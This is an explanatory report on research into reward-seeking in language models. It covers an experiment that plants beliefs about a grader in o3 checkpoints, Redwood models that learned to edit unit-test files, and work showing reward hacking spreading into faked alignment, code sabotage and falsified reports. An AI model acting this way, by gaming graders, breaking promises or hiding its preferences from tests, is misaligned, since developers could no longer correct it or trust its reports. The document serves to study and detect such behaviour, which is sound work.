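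The researchers took four o3 checkpoints, from early to late in the training run, and fine-tuned 36 copies of each, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other parties grew over the run. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

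The trend was clear on the short Python problems and on a task about broken promises. On ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises, the increase was smaller, and for some pairs the change was uncertain or slightly negative. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect that the model recalled the planted beliefs less often on some tasks, which would hide reward-seeking where it existed.

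### Keeping a promise when the grader wants honesty

The researchers repeated the test with honesty, because quotation marks matter little to anyone. The model could finish a programming task only by using a restricted editing tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it then had to either break its promise or fail the task. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and another learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

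| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Reversing the beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late one. In a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, the difference was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

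The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any of the documents, so that figure does not show an effect of telling the model that lying is rewarded. The documents had their large effect when they described a grader that rewards honesty, which makes the 9% the more informative figure. In that condition the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished, and the checkpoint usually finished tasks. It still gave up the task in most cases, apparently because it believed the grader would prefer that.

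This comes close to Turner's test, in which a system chooses reward without the completed task. It doesn't fully meet the test, because a model might value honesty for other reasons, and the documents may have reminded it of them. This probably explains why both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner defines a reward optimizer. Their definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants approval to protect some other goal, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The models also had no opportunity to seize control of their reward, so the experiment is not evidence for the catastrophe that Cohen and colleagues describe.

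In one transcript, a late checkpoint used single quotation marks because it remembered that the grader liked them, but it didn't mention the leadership's opposite preference. Later checkpoints may simply recall facts about graders more readily, which would widen the gap without any deliberate choice of grader over developer. The researchers examined several such explanations and concluded that none adequately accounts for the trend. This may not be a separate explanation anyway, because a model that thinks first of the grader whenever it starts a task is already partway to serving it.

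The study is also limited to one training run of one family of models, and mostly to short tasks. Each result comes from a single fine-tuned copy, although the rates stayed within about six percentage points when the researchers repeated one setting five times with an earlier recipe and a smaller model. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that customers used. The planted documents described an automatic grader of code, and the run was meant to improve capability rather than to satisfy people. A policy trained against a reward model for pleasant conversation may have fewer clues about its grader and less reason to think about it. Nobody has yet published the same measurement for such a policy.

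### Models that had learned to cheat

If the method works, it should give high readings for models that are known to exploit their graders. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two such models, one made from gpt-oss-120b and the other from Kimi K2.5, both of which have published parameters. Redwood had trained both on programming tasks with a verifiable reward for passing unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

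Højmark and colleagues applied the same procedure to these models and to the originals. On short Python problems, they measured the shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists, averaged over the three other parties. For gpt-oss-120b, the shift rose from 33 percentage points in the original to 86 in the model that had learned to cheat, while for Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently got the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalised its training more. The Kimi result is also harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and a model from another company may have little reason to follow either's preferences.

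The planted documents never mentioned editing test files. Learning that trick alone would not explain why a model changed its quotation marks or lists to suit a grader, so the larger gaps suggest that training had also strengthened a general tendency to do what the grader rewards. The researchers propose measuring the gap during training as an early warning that a grader is rewarding something its developers didn't intend, but they haven't tested whether the warning would come in time.

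Learning to cheat can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to do things that the training had not rewarded: it pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including the study's own code.

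Ordinary safety training with chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, varying the safety training so that it covered more than conversation, and telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

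The third remedy, inoculation prompting, has a reasonable rationale, though it seems perverse. When a model is rewarded for cheating against its instructions, training strengthens both the cheating and a readiness to defy the people in charge. Permitting the cheating in the instructions avoids strengthening the defiance. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial solution, and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour in some circumstances. It also leaves developers with a model that cheats, so it is best used as a second line of defence for the exploits they fail to prevent.

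### Why a better grader may not be enough

Preventing the cheating requires a grader that makes fewer mistakes, which is also the aim of most research on reward models. Suppose each task earns 1 if the grader approves of the output and 0 if it doesn't, and on 5% of tasks the grader approves of the wrong output instead of the right one. A policy that always does what its developers intend earns an average of 0.95. A policy that always produces the output the grader approves of earns 1, so training favours the reward-seeking policy.

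If developers reduce the grader's mistakes to 1%, the first policy earns 0.99 and the advantage nearly disappears. With a perfect grader, both policies earn 1 and produce the same outputs. Training then favours neither, so the network keeps whatever tendency it already had, including any tendency to seek reward.

This assumes that the reward-seeker always guesses correctly what the grader will reward. If it guesses wrong on 2% of tasks, it earns 0.98. That is still more than the well-intentioned policy earns when the grader is wrong 5% of the time, but less than it earns when the grader is wrong 1% of the time. A good grader can therefore favour the policy that developers want as long as guessing what the grader will reward is harder than doing the job properly. More capable models will probably guess better, and Højmark and colleagues expect further training to reduce wrong guesses.

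The difference between the two policies matters when the grader is absent or wrong. A policy that shares its developers' intent can still act on that intent, but a reward-seeker has to act on its beliefs about a grader that may not exist, or satisfy one that is easy to fool. Testing before release may not reveal the difference, because the model is being graded during a test too. Training against bad behaviour has a similar weakness, since a reward-seeker might learn only that graders now penalise it. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from their earlier work, in which training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

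A tendency to follow the grader isn't always harmful. Convincing the late o3 checkpoint that its grader valued honesty made it keep its promise 91% of the time. This is useful if developers can maintain that belief, including in deployment, where the model might notice that nobody is checking.

To tell the two kinds of policy apart, researchers must create situations in which the grader and the developer want different things, without the model recognising them as tests. They can currently do this by planting beliefs in the model. Højmark and colleagues searched their experiments' outputs and found no clear sign that the models doubted what they had read. They are unsure how long the method will keep working, because a model that realised its beliefs had been altered could hide the preferences the test is meant to reveal.
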